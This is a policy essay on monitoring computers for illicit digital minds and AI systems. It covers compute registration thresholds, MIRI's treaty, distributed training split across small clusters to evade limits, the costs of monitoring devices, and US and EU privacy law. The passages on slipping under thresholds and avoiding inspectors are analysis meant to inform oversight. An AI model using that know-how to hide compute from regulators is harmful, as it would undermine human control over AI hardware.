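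An owner could also save on chips by running the mind slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, it needs a hundredth of the arithmetic per second but just as much memory. If he kept the 50 TB version on storage drives that deliver 10 gigabytes per second, and each step of the simulation had to read all of it, one step would take 5,000 seconds. The roadmap assumes 100 steps for each second of the mind's time at this level, so an eight-hour working day would take about 450 years.

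Eugene Izhikevich ran into this trade-off in 2005, when he simulated 10^11 neurons on 27 processors and one second of brain activity took 50 days. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them each time it needed them. That works for a brain with random wiring, but an emulation has to store the wiring of a particular person.

### What recent simulations suggest

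*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain". It calculates the needs of two simplified brain models. In the first, neurons merely add up their inputs and fire. The second divides each neuron into five compartments and lets the strength of connections vary over short periods. The report concludes that a human brain would take a large cluster, but one within the capabilities of Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI built with 100,000 H100 chips.

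Both models leave out long-term learning, so the resulting mind couldn't form new memories. An emulated accountant, for example, would forget every new client and be of little use to a firm. A commercially useful emulation would therefore probably need more computing power than these calculations suggest, unless someone finds shortcuts.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating each connection only when a signal arrives, instead of ten thousand times a second, could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. This method suits neuromorphic chips, which are designed to imitate networks of neurons. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections. About 75 such systems would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but nearly 8,000 would be needed to hold 10^15 connections. A law that registered only AI accelerators would not cover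 these machines.

The shortcut does not reduce the amount of memory needed, and computers' memory has grown much more slowly than their speed. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times the memory. If that pattern continues, a legal threshold based on memory will stay useful for longer than one based on speed.

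In the largest practical test that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues simulated a brain at human scale on 14,012 graphics chips. They tuned the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, which communication delays make unlikely, running it in real time would take 0.9 to 1.7 million of these older chips. The model's wiring came from averages over small blocks of tissue, so it was not an emulation of any particular person.

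*CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator that runs on the supercomputer LineShine at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, a tenth of the roadmap's estimate. For now, work on anything resembling a whole human brain happens on machines too large to hide in a basement.

### AI systems that fit on a few chips

A digital mind doesn't have to copy a brain. Carlsmith (2020) estimated, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several approaches, such as adding up the signals that cross the brain's connections and scaling up from artificial systems that imitate part of the visual cortex.

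Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which is between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He set memory aside and warned against using his figures to judge which real computers would be sufficient. He also said his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

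Existing AI models show how small the hardware can be. The largest openly published models take up about 1 TB, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). Thirteen H100s can hold that. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 16 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. Few people think such a small model has a mind, but if a somewhat better one did, the authorities would have to assume that any gaming computer might be running it.

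Counting chips would also reveal little about the number of copies. A server can hold one set of parameters and use it to answer many people at once, each in a separate conversation. If each conversation counted as a mind, a firm could go from ten minds to forty without buying any hardware.

Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but someone else can then run it on a few. Barnett therefore considers it far cheaper to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it, and other states may have no way to verify that he has deleted every copy. The same probably applies to AI systems with minds. The state can concentrate on large data centres until someone creates such a system, but after that it has to watch every machine that could run a copy.

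### Where a registration threshold would fall

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. Every supercomputer would have to be registered, and so would three servers in one building with eight H100 chips each.

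MIRI designed the threshold for AI training, but it would also cover emulations. Under the speed limit alone, an unregistered cluster could run sixteen minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but even one of them would exceed the memory limit. Hanson's emulation needs about 98 times the permitted memory, and the roadmap's version based on groups of neurons needs 39 times the permitted amount.

An AI model of 1 TB, by contrast, fits below the memory limit with 280 GB to spare. A law on digital minds would need a lower threshold than MIRI's to cover such a system, and would have to require individual accelerators to be registered to cover one that fits on a single chip. It would also have to include ordinary server memory, which MIRI's limit excludes, in case a mind could run from there at a tolerable speed.

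Thresholds for AI also go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To remain equally strict, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two after two years at the slowest of these rates, or below one within a year at the fastest. It is unknown whether the computing needed to run an emulation would fall at a similar rate.

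### Small clusters on ordinary networks

MIRI at first set only the speed limit. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why it added the memory limit. A project might spread its training over many small clusters, each below the speed limit, and connect them over ordinary networks. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one cluster would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

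A MIRI researcher reviewed the literature on such training and built a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments. In the simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a leading model and required five times as many sites. The full study was still unpublished at the time. MIRI argues that an operation with tens of thousands of sites would be very hard to keep secret, because technicians would have to visit each one and any of them might report it. A surprise inspection of one site might also reveal its links to the rest.

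Distance would make it much harder to split a single emulation in this way. Brain simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and light travels only 20 km through fibre in that time. A message between sites 1,000 km apart takes 5 milliseconds, or 50 steps. If the parts had to exchange results at every step, the mind would run at least 50 times slower than a human one.

But none of this helps against minds that each fit in one small cluster, because their owner doesn't need to connect the sites and can use just one.

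### Data centres, gaming cards and weapons

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The group is much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices with sensitive uses, where it judges verification to be "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years.

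This contrast doesn't settle how hard it would be to monitor phones and home computers. Weapons are hard to inspect partly because armies refuse to reveal how the weapons work, and most laptops don't raise that problem. The favourable verdict applies to small data centres as well as giant ones. Harack and colleagues include small centres in their plan because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart expect the same difficulty and mention sites with 5,000 chips as ones that could be used together.

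Like Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, the Oxford plan combines cryptographic fingerprints with checks in a separate data centre, which the parties would jointly build and guard. Equipment outside the chips might be ready after several months of concentrated effort, but new functions inside chips would take years to design and to spread through the world's stock of chips.

Harack and colleagues leave open whether the rules should cover gaming cards, the best of which they consider nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave a significant share of AI work unregulated. The exemption might be harmless if every digital mind needs terabytes of fast memory, but otherwise it might defeat the law completely.

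### What there is to count

AI accelerators are the easiest hardware to count. A January 2026 total for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei was 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips would draw more than 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption, even before server and building overheads are included.

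The total comes from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the highest confidence to its figures for Nvidia, which reports its revenue in detail, and the lowest to those for Amazon. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while MIRI uses 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster near the threshold could be legal under one definition and illegal under the other, so a law would have to specify which definition applies.

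Any such count soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Another year of that growth would bring it to about 45 million. As the title suggests, inspectors couldn't cover most of the hardware by visiting a handful of famous AI companies.

The ranges that Koopmanschap and Barten cite allow for about 1,000 data centres above 10 MW and 20,000 above 0.1 MW. Even a complete count of home computers, however, wouldn't show how many could run a digital mind until somebody knew what a digital mind needs.

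### Three possible budgets

No one seems to have published the cost of monitoring computers for digital minds, but a rough calculation can show what the cost depends on:

yearly cost = sites × cost per site + chips × cost per chip + share of performance lost × value of computing

The narrowest scheme covers large data centres. A wider one covers all AI accelerators, and the widest adds every home or office computer that might run a digital mind. Most of the inputs to the estimates are guesses, so this section lists them for readers to replace with their own.

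| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 1,000 | Within the range for sites above 10 MW |
| Smaller data centres | 19,000 | Within the range for sites above 0.1 MW |
| AI accelerators | 20 million | Koopmanschap and Barten's total, rounded |
| Accelerators in large data centres | 16 million | Guess |
| Other capable computers | 500 million | Guess |
| Inspection of a large data centre | $5 million a year | About one inspector on site every day, at the IAEA's average cost |
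| Inspection of a smaller data centre | $100,000 a year | About nine inspector-days at the same cost |
| Inspection of other computers | $10 a year each | A $500 visit to 2 percent of them |
| Monitoring device | $100 a year per accelerator or computer | Guess, including installation and repairs |
| Performance lost | 1 percent | As if owners repeated a hundredth of their work |
| Value of computing | $10,000 a year per accelerator, $200 per other computer | Guess |

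A value of $10,000 a year for an accelerator comes to $1.14 an hour. Nvidia's sales provide a rough check on the assumed total of $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the company earned about $264 billion from computing chips between early 2022 and October 2025. Spread over four years of use, that is $66 billion a year, excluding electricity, buildings and other makers' chips. The assumed total is therefore rather high, but people presumably buy computing because it is worth more to them than it costs.

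With these inputs the yearly costs, in billions of dollars, are:

| Scheme | Inspecting sites | Devices | Lost performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| All AI accelerators | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| All capable computers | 11.9 | 52.0 | 3.0 | 66.9 |

Even the cheapest scheme would cost roughly fifty times the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. But that is only about 5 percent of the assumed value of the computing it covers, which the industry could probably afford. Extending the scheme to all accelerators would cost little more, because brief visits to small sites are cheap. Including home and office computers would raise the cost much more, with $50 billion of the increase going to the devices attached to them.

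### Which assumptions matter most

For home computers, the total depends almost entirely on how many machines the law covers and what each device costs. Every additional 100 million computers add $11.2 billion a year. If ordinary software could replace the device for $10 a year instead of $100, the widest scheme would cost about $22 billion, but a dishonest owner could falsify the software's reports.

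The most important uncertainty for data centres is how much performance they would lose. Reading a chip's built-in sensors didn't measurably slow it in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, so the loss might be close to zero. A scheme that repeated a tenth of all work would reduce performance by about 10 percent, which would raise the cost for large data centres from $8.2 billion to $22.6 billion, and for all accelerators from $10.9 billion to $28.9 billion.

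Most of this spending could also be unnecessary if a mind needs a lot of computing power. If an emulation needs 100,000 accelerators and no AI system has a mind, the world's 20 million accelerators could fill at most 200 sites large enough to run one. Inspectors could watch all 200 for $1 billion a year, without attaching anything to the chips. But if a mind can run on a gaming card, even $66.9 billion might not be enough, because the formula estimates what a scheme would cost but doesn't show that it would work.

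Governments could lower the cost by moving accelerators into fewer buildings, as both MIRI's treaty and Barnett's plan require. This would save much of the $1.9 billion for smaller data centres, but owners would have to pay for the move, and some could no longer use machines on their own premises. The cost of the scheme for all accelerators would rise to $18.9 billion if the number of accelerators tripled while the number of sites stayed the same.

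### Costs outside the budgets

Harack and colleagues say that states seeking greater certainty might have to accept weaker security, delays and slower computing, as well as spend money. They give no figures, but delay alone could be expensive. If the number of accelerators had tripled in a year to 20 million, about 13 million would be new. If installing and approving the devices kept each new chip idle for one month, the lost computing would be worth about $11 billion, slightly more than the yearly budget for monitoring all accelerators.

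Nvidia's objection to kill switches, that hackers could use them too, also applies to monitoring devices. If millions of computers contain the same device, a single flaw could expose all of them. If a thief used the flaw to steal an AI model, the developer might lose its lead over competitors. Hospitals, banks and armies would have particular reason to object, and ordinary owners would lose privacy.

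Owners would have trouble checking what the device does. Harack and colleagues note that chip companies guard their designs closely, and that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler equipment outside the chip is easier to trust, because the parties could jointly build it using older manufacturing methods. Inspectors would still see the layout of a data centre and might learn which customers use it, which is information competitors would pay for.

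Chipmakers might lose sales if foreign customers preferred chips without monitors. Nvidia's revenue from computing chips was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year, or about $148 billion a year at that rate. Losing 1 percent of that would cost the company about $1.5 billion a year. The effect on enforcement could be worse than the effect on Nvidia, because the lost customers would be running digital minds on chips that the authorities couldn't monitor.

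### Switching the chips off

Barnett suggests that states that don't trust any monitoring device could, as a last resort, power down or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Checking that a chip has no power is much simpler than checking what it computes, but the owners would lose the use of their chips. With the values assumed above, switching off every accelerator would cost $200 billion a year, about eighteen times as much as monitoring them.

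Briefly shutting down one building would cost far less. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators would lose computing worth about $274,000 a day. Police who had good reason to suspect the accounting firm could stop its machines for a day, search them and compensate the firm if they found nothing.

But cutting the power would erase any digital mind that nobody had saved, along with the evidence that it had been there, because accelerator memory loses its contents without electricity. The police would first have to pause every mind in the building and save its current state. They would need either the owner's cooperation or enough access to the running machines to do this without the owner's help.

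## Privacy and civil liberties

Before cutting the accounting firm's power, the police would have to save every mind on its machines, including each digital accountant's memories of its clients' finances. One lawful search could therefore expose to the state the private affairs of a thousand clients whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. How much privacy people would lose depends on where the monitoring takes place and how much detail it records.

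### What monitoring would expose

In a cloud company's data centre, monitoring mainly affects the customers. A power meter shows when each machine was busy but doesn't reveal anyone's files. The company's accounts show who was renting the machine. An official with both records could notice that a drug company started a large computation just after a trial ended, or that a law firm known for takeovers used its machines all weekend. Reading the machines' memory would reveal far more, including patients' records and people's private conversations with AI systems.

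A firm that runs its own computers would expose its trade secrets to inspectors. An AI company's most valuable property may be one file of parameters, and an inspector who copied it would have the company's product. Checks that re-run samples of the firm's work also need the original inputs, which often come from customers.

A home computer may hold diaries, photographs, medical letters and years of conversation with an AI system. Someone who has had a brain scan might also keep a backup there, including memories he has never told anyone. Even a device that recorded only activity would show when the household was awake, asleep or away.

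### American law on searches

In the United States the main limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A court first asks whether the government conducted a search. If it did, and it was looking for evidence of a crime, it usually needed a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant has to specify what the police may search.

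In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that federal agents needed a warrant to scan a private home with a thermal imager. The agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under strong lamps, so they scanned his house from the street and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used this, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. The Court held that the scan was a search because the agents had used a device that the public didn't generally use, and had learned details of the home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. Police who scanned houses for rooms full of accelerators would be doing much the same thing, although thermal cameras are now cheap enough that a court might have to reconsider whether the public generally uses them.

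In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when its meters recorded each household's electricity use every 15 minutes. Such readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they use. The court found the search reasonable because the city was trying to run its grid better and wasn't looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them.

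In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, because it holds so much personal information. Police had stopped David Riley for driving with an expired registration and arrested him after finding guns in his car. They then searched his phone without a warrant and found evidence linking him to an earlier shooting. Under the ruling, police may still seize a phone and secure it while they apply for a warrant.

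The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent decision on digital searches is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to supply location data for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

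The Court held 6–3 in June 2026 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. But it left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so it is still unclear how far the police may search through innocent people's data to find a suspect.

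Businesses generally have less protection from searches than homes do. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police visited a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and asked the owner for his licence and his list of vehicles. He had neither, so they checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. The state can inspect such businesses without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, needs surprise visits to serve that interest, and has a statute that gives owners notice of inspections and limits what inspectors may do.

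*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand, and hotelkeepers who refused could be jailed. The Court struck the rule down by 5 votes to 4 because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard.

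### How monitoring might fare in American courts

No court has ruled on monitoring computers for digital minds, so what follows is inference from these and a few other cases. The outcome might also change if judges saw digital minds as victims with interests of their own.

Courts would probably allow some monitoring of data centres. The government could argue that companies hosting digital minds are closely regulated, particularly if the law licensed them and fixed in advance what inspectors may examine. If that failed, *Patel* would still allow inspections, but the operator could have a neutral official review the demand first. That delay might give the accounting firm time to send its thirty extra accountants abroad. The Court foresaw a similar problem in *Patel* and said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may guard the records until the hearing. The police could likewise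 disconnect the accounting firm's network and pause its machines.

The customers of a data centre have privacy rights of their own. After *Chatrie*, the government would probably need a warrant to read their files, even if the operator was willing to hand them over. If the police asked a cloud company to name every customer whose power use suggested an emulation, the request would resemble a geofence search, because it would start with every customer and narrow the list to a few suspects. A court might treat it more leniently, because power readings reveal less about a person's life than location data does.

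The Fourth Amendment could still apply if the government ordered the company to do the monitoring. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways ran, because federal rules required or encouraged the tests.

Continuous monitoring of home computers would be much harder to defend. It would intrude on both the home, as in *Kyllo*, and personal files, as in *Riley*, without the harmless purpose for which the court upheld Naperville's meters. A state that wanted random inspections could cite *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which the Supreme Court allowed warrants for housing inspections across a whole area without evidence against any particular home. But those inspectors were looking for problems like faulty wiring, whereas someone inspecting a computer for an illegal mind would be searching private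 files for evidence of a crime.

Private inspection, which reports only whether someone has broken the rule, might have a better chance in court. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that letting a police dog sniff a car for drugs during a lawful traffic stop wasn't a search, because the dog could reveal only something illegal. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held that bringing such a dog to someone's front door was a search. A monitoring device would be inside the house, and whether it revealed only illegal activity would depend on its rate of false alarms.

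### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 about a similar conflict between protecting privacy and finding hidden victims. Its proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call Chat Control, would set permanent rules for finding images of child abuse in private messages, and possibly for detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them.

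In the meantime, a temporary law lets companies scan messages voluntarily. An earlier version expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). EU governments then sent the Parliament a new version. In July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but rejection at second reading required 360 votes. According to the digital rights group EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), more than 100 members were absent, which in effect helped the law pass.

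The new law applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. It excludes messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, it also rules out client-side scanning, in which software on the user's own device checks messages before encryption. The earlier law permitted such scanning.

Negotiators have also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about other messages at the start of December 2026. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, and to require prior approval, which press reports say would come from a judge. The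 next round of talks was due on 8 December.

Child protection groups want wider detection of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove these images from the internet, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without prompt agreement on the EU law, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). The foundation also considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. One of its officials told TechRadar, in *Chat Control*, that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because the abuse is so widespread.

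About 600 researchers opposed the EU's "Chat Control" proposal in an open letter on 1 December. They wrote that the usual software for recognising known images is easier to fool than its makers claimed, and that nobody can detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* reports their warning that such errors could expose millions of innocent people's messages. They compared the system to "installing a camera in every living room" to detect domestic disputes, and supported the Parliament's demand to scan only suspects identified by a court.

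*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers, argues that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception carried out on everyone's devices. Criminals can study the scanner on their own phones until they find a way around it. Ordinary users can't tell what the scanner is looking for, so a government could quietly add political material to the list. The scanner also gives hackers another program to attack.

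In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching program and made pairs of different images that it treated as the same. Apple had planned further checks to catch false matches, but it dropped the project in 2022.

Monitoring home computers for digital minds would have the same weaknesses as scanning them for child sexual abuse. Searching for the file of a known stolen emulation is like matching a known image, and could work until the thief altered or encrypted the file. Looking for an unknown mind, or for cruelty, is more like detecting grooming, because the software has to interpret what it finds. It would probably perform worse than grooming detection, because people agree less about what counts as a digital mind or as cruelty to one than about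 what counts as a child.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to limit the government's power to restrict computing. Montana's governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) in April of that year. Under the Act, any government restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to adopt one.

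A rule that people may run only declared programs would clearly have to pass this test. A sensor that records power use might not have to, because the act covers government actions that restrict the "common or intended use" of a computer, and the sensor may restrict nothing. The argument that the act applies would be stronger if the sensor slowed the machine or if its presence stopped people from using encryption.

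The state would then have to show a compelling interest, which the act defines as one of the highest order "in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Its examples include preventing fraud and protecting minors from harmful deepfakes, but it doesn't define "the public", and a court might decide that the term excludes software. The state could more easily justify monitoring computers for dangerous AI, which threatens humans, than for mistreatment of digital minds. In either case, it would have to explain why licensing large data centres and searching suspects' computers weren't enough.

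The act binds only state and local government in Montana, so Congress could still require monitors in every computer there. A later Montana legislature could also make an exception for digital minds. Opponents might then challenge the exception under the state constitution, because the act describes the right to compute as part of the constitution's protections for property and free expression.

### Hidden victims and universal surveillance

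People who favour monitoring argue that privacy has never included a right to hold someone captive at home. A human captive might escape or attract a neighbour's attention, but a digital one can't do either unless the owner allows it. Bostrom and Shulman think that some digital minds could have stronger interests than any human, so a single digital victim might lose more than a human victim could. If so, the inconvenience of a sensor in every computer seems minor by comparison.

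One reply is that people can already torture animals in secret, yet no state puts a camera in every home with a dog. Societies accept some hidden cruelty for the sake of privacy, though they may be wrong to. The comparison is also weaker if one computer can hold many victims, or if an owner can design a mind to feel more pain than any animal.

A more serious objection is that governments could use the monitors for other purposes. A government that can search every computer for unregistered minds can also search for banned books, lists of protesters or encryption programs. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* reports that the researchers who wrote to the EU fear the same kind of "function creep", in which authorities gradually put a surveillance system to new uses. The danger would be greater in a society with many digital citizens, because a hostile government could use the monitors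 to find and delete its digital opponents.

A universal monitoring system would also be a single point of failure. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a computer security breach in a mostly digital society could lead to mass murder. They add that an attacker who replaced a digital population but left the hardware intact could take over the country's production, and so would have more to gain than from bombing a city. If monitors could read and pause the minds on every machine, whoever stole control of them might be able to carry out such an attack everywhere at once. Sensors that only measured power use would be much less dangerous, but also much less useful for detecting abuse.

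The best-known argument for universal surveillance is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom argues that although inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, somebody may one day invent a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For instance, if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials, a few people in every million might be enough to ruin the world. A state would then have to stop nearly all of them in advance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might do this. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that such a system could support a lasting tyranny.

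Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that work on existential risk can encourage dangerous countermeasures, including mass surveillance. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that changes of leader and the example of freer countries weakened past totalitarian states. Better surveillance and a world government could remove these weaknesses. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. An emulated dictator would increase this risk, because he needn't age and could fill the police with copies of himself.

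Bostrom's argument for universal monitoring fits dangerous AI better than it fits cruelty to digital minds. Stopping 99 percent of dangerous systems may achieve very little if a single hidden one could destroy civilisation. But a state that prevents 99 percent of torture has spared 99 percent of the victims, and it can ask whether sparing the rest is worth a monitor in every home. The more abuse it can prevent by guarding files, licensing chips and searching suspects' computers, the weaker the case for universal monitoring. The case would be strongest if digital minds ran on cheap hardware, many people abused them and no other measure worked. The state would also need a device that could recognise abuse, and no such device exists.

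### The digital mind's own privacy

Reading an emulated person's memory may reveal more than searching a human's home. Besides what an accountant owns and has written down, the police may learn what she thinks of her employer, whom she loves and what she dreamed last night.

American law might not give a digital mind any say in whether the computer she runs on is searched. If the law doesn't regard her as a person, she presumably has no Fourth Amendment rights, so only the computer's owner can object to the search. The owner might be her abuser, and even an honest owner could consent to a search that she would have refused.

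If the law treated a digital mind as a person, searching her memory for evidence against her would also raise a question under the Fifth Amendment, which says that nobody can be forced to testify against themselves. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to take a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver because blood isn't testimony. But it suggested that forcing someone to take a lie detector test might be different, even though the test measures only bodily reactions. Reading someone's memories seems closer to a lie detector test than to taking a blood sample.

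Bostrom and Shulman accept some monitoring of an AI's thoughts to prevent "mind crime" within them. They think that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech and reproduction, has to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities. This monitoring could become intrusive. For example, they would allow a well-off digital actor to play a character in pain, but not by creating an inner model of the character that really suffered. The two performances might look identical, so an inspector would have to examine the actor's thoughts to tell them apart.

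This reasoning doesn't justify reading every digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman themselves hold that significant consciousness needs significant computation. A human who imagines a character presumably doesn't create a second person, and neither would an emulation with no more computing power than a human brain. The law could therefore exempt ordinary emulations and monitor the thoughts only of AIs large enough to contain another mind.

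Inspection could harm even an innocent mind. Someone under a repressive government can at least keep her opinions to herself, but a digital citizen who knows that inspectors read minds may become afraid to think certain things. Inspectors could reduce this harm by starting with evidence that doesn't involve thoughts, such as the number of copies running, and then interviewing each mind without its owner present. They would read a mind's memory only if it agreed, or if there was strong evidence that its owner had prevented it from speaking freely. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and innocent minds that inspectors have read could deserve it too.

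### Warrants and other safeguards

A warrant requirement protects most people because the police need evidence before they search. But it does little for a mind whose owner never deals with anyone, since the police are unlikely to get evidence about it. Monitoring devices could supply that evidence, but only if they were very accurate. If one computer in 10,000 held an illegal mind, a device that erred only once in a thousand cases would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one, the same ratio as for the inspector that forgets. A judge should hardly accept such an alarm as probable cause. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the devices could flag no more than about one innocent owner in 10,000.

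Warrants also take time. If a judge needs 30 minutes to approve one, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human lives through about three weeks. *Riley* and *Patel* suggest shortening the wait by securing the evidence first and searching it later. Police with good grounds for suspicion could pause the machine and apply for a warrant, reading nothing until they had it. This would stop any abuse immediately, and an innocent mind would lose half an hour of outside time without noticing. The power to pause people is dangerous, so the law would have to limit how long a pause could last and punish officials who paused a machine without grounds.

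Size thresholds protect homes most reliably, because a law that doesn't apply to a household's computer can't be used as an excuse to search it. They also direct inspectors towards businesses, where American courts allow more inspection. This protection lasts only while digital minds need large machines. If better hardware or software lets them run on smaller ones, the state will have to choose between extending its monitoring to homes and letting small violations go undetected. The law should require a new legislative vote before officials can lower the threshold.

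Independent oversight needs information that officials may prefer to keep secret. The EU's temporary scanning law is a useful model. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lawmakers acknowledge that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including innocent ones. They call for the least intrusive technology available and for yearly reports on the data scanned, the cases found, the errors made and the outcome of complaints. They also say companies should delete data as soon as they no longer need it, and no later than 12 months after detecting suspected abuse. Similar reports on digital minds would let outsiders see whether a monitoring scheme was finding victims or mostly accusing innocent people. But an overseer can count false alarms only if someone investigates each alarm, and the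 reports wouldn't include victims the scheme missed.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. Europe's temporary scanning law lapsed for almost four months, and its opponents used the new vote to get encrypted messages excluded. The law returned, however, even though more members voted to reject it than to keep it. A stronger rule for digital minds would end monitoring powers unless an absolute majority of the legislature voted to renew them, so absent members would count against renewal.

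Expiry works less well for hardware. When Europe's law lapsed, companies lost their permission to scan, but a monitor built into a chip stays there after its legal authority ends. Such monitors could be designed to stop reporting unless they received a new cryptographic key each year, with a court holding part of the key and the legislature holding the other part, but a future government could still seize both. Sensors outside the chips would be safer because owners could unplug them when the law expired.
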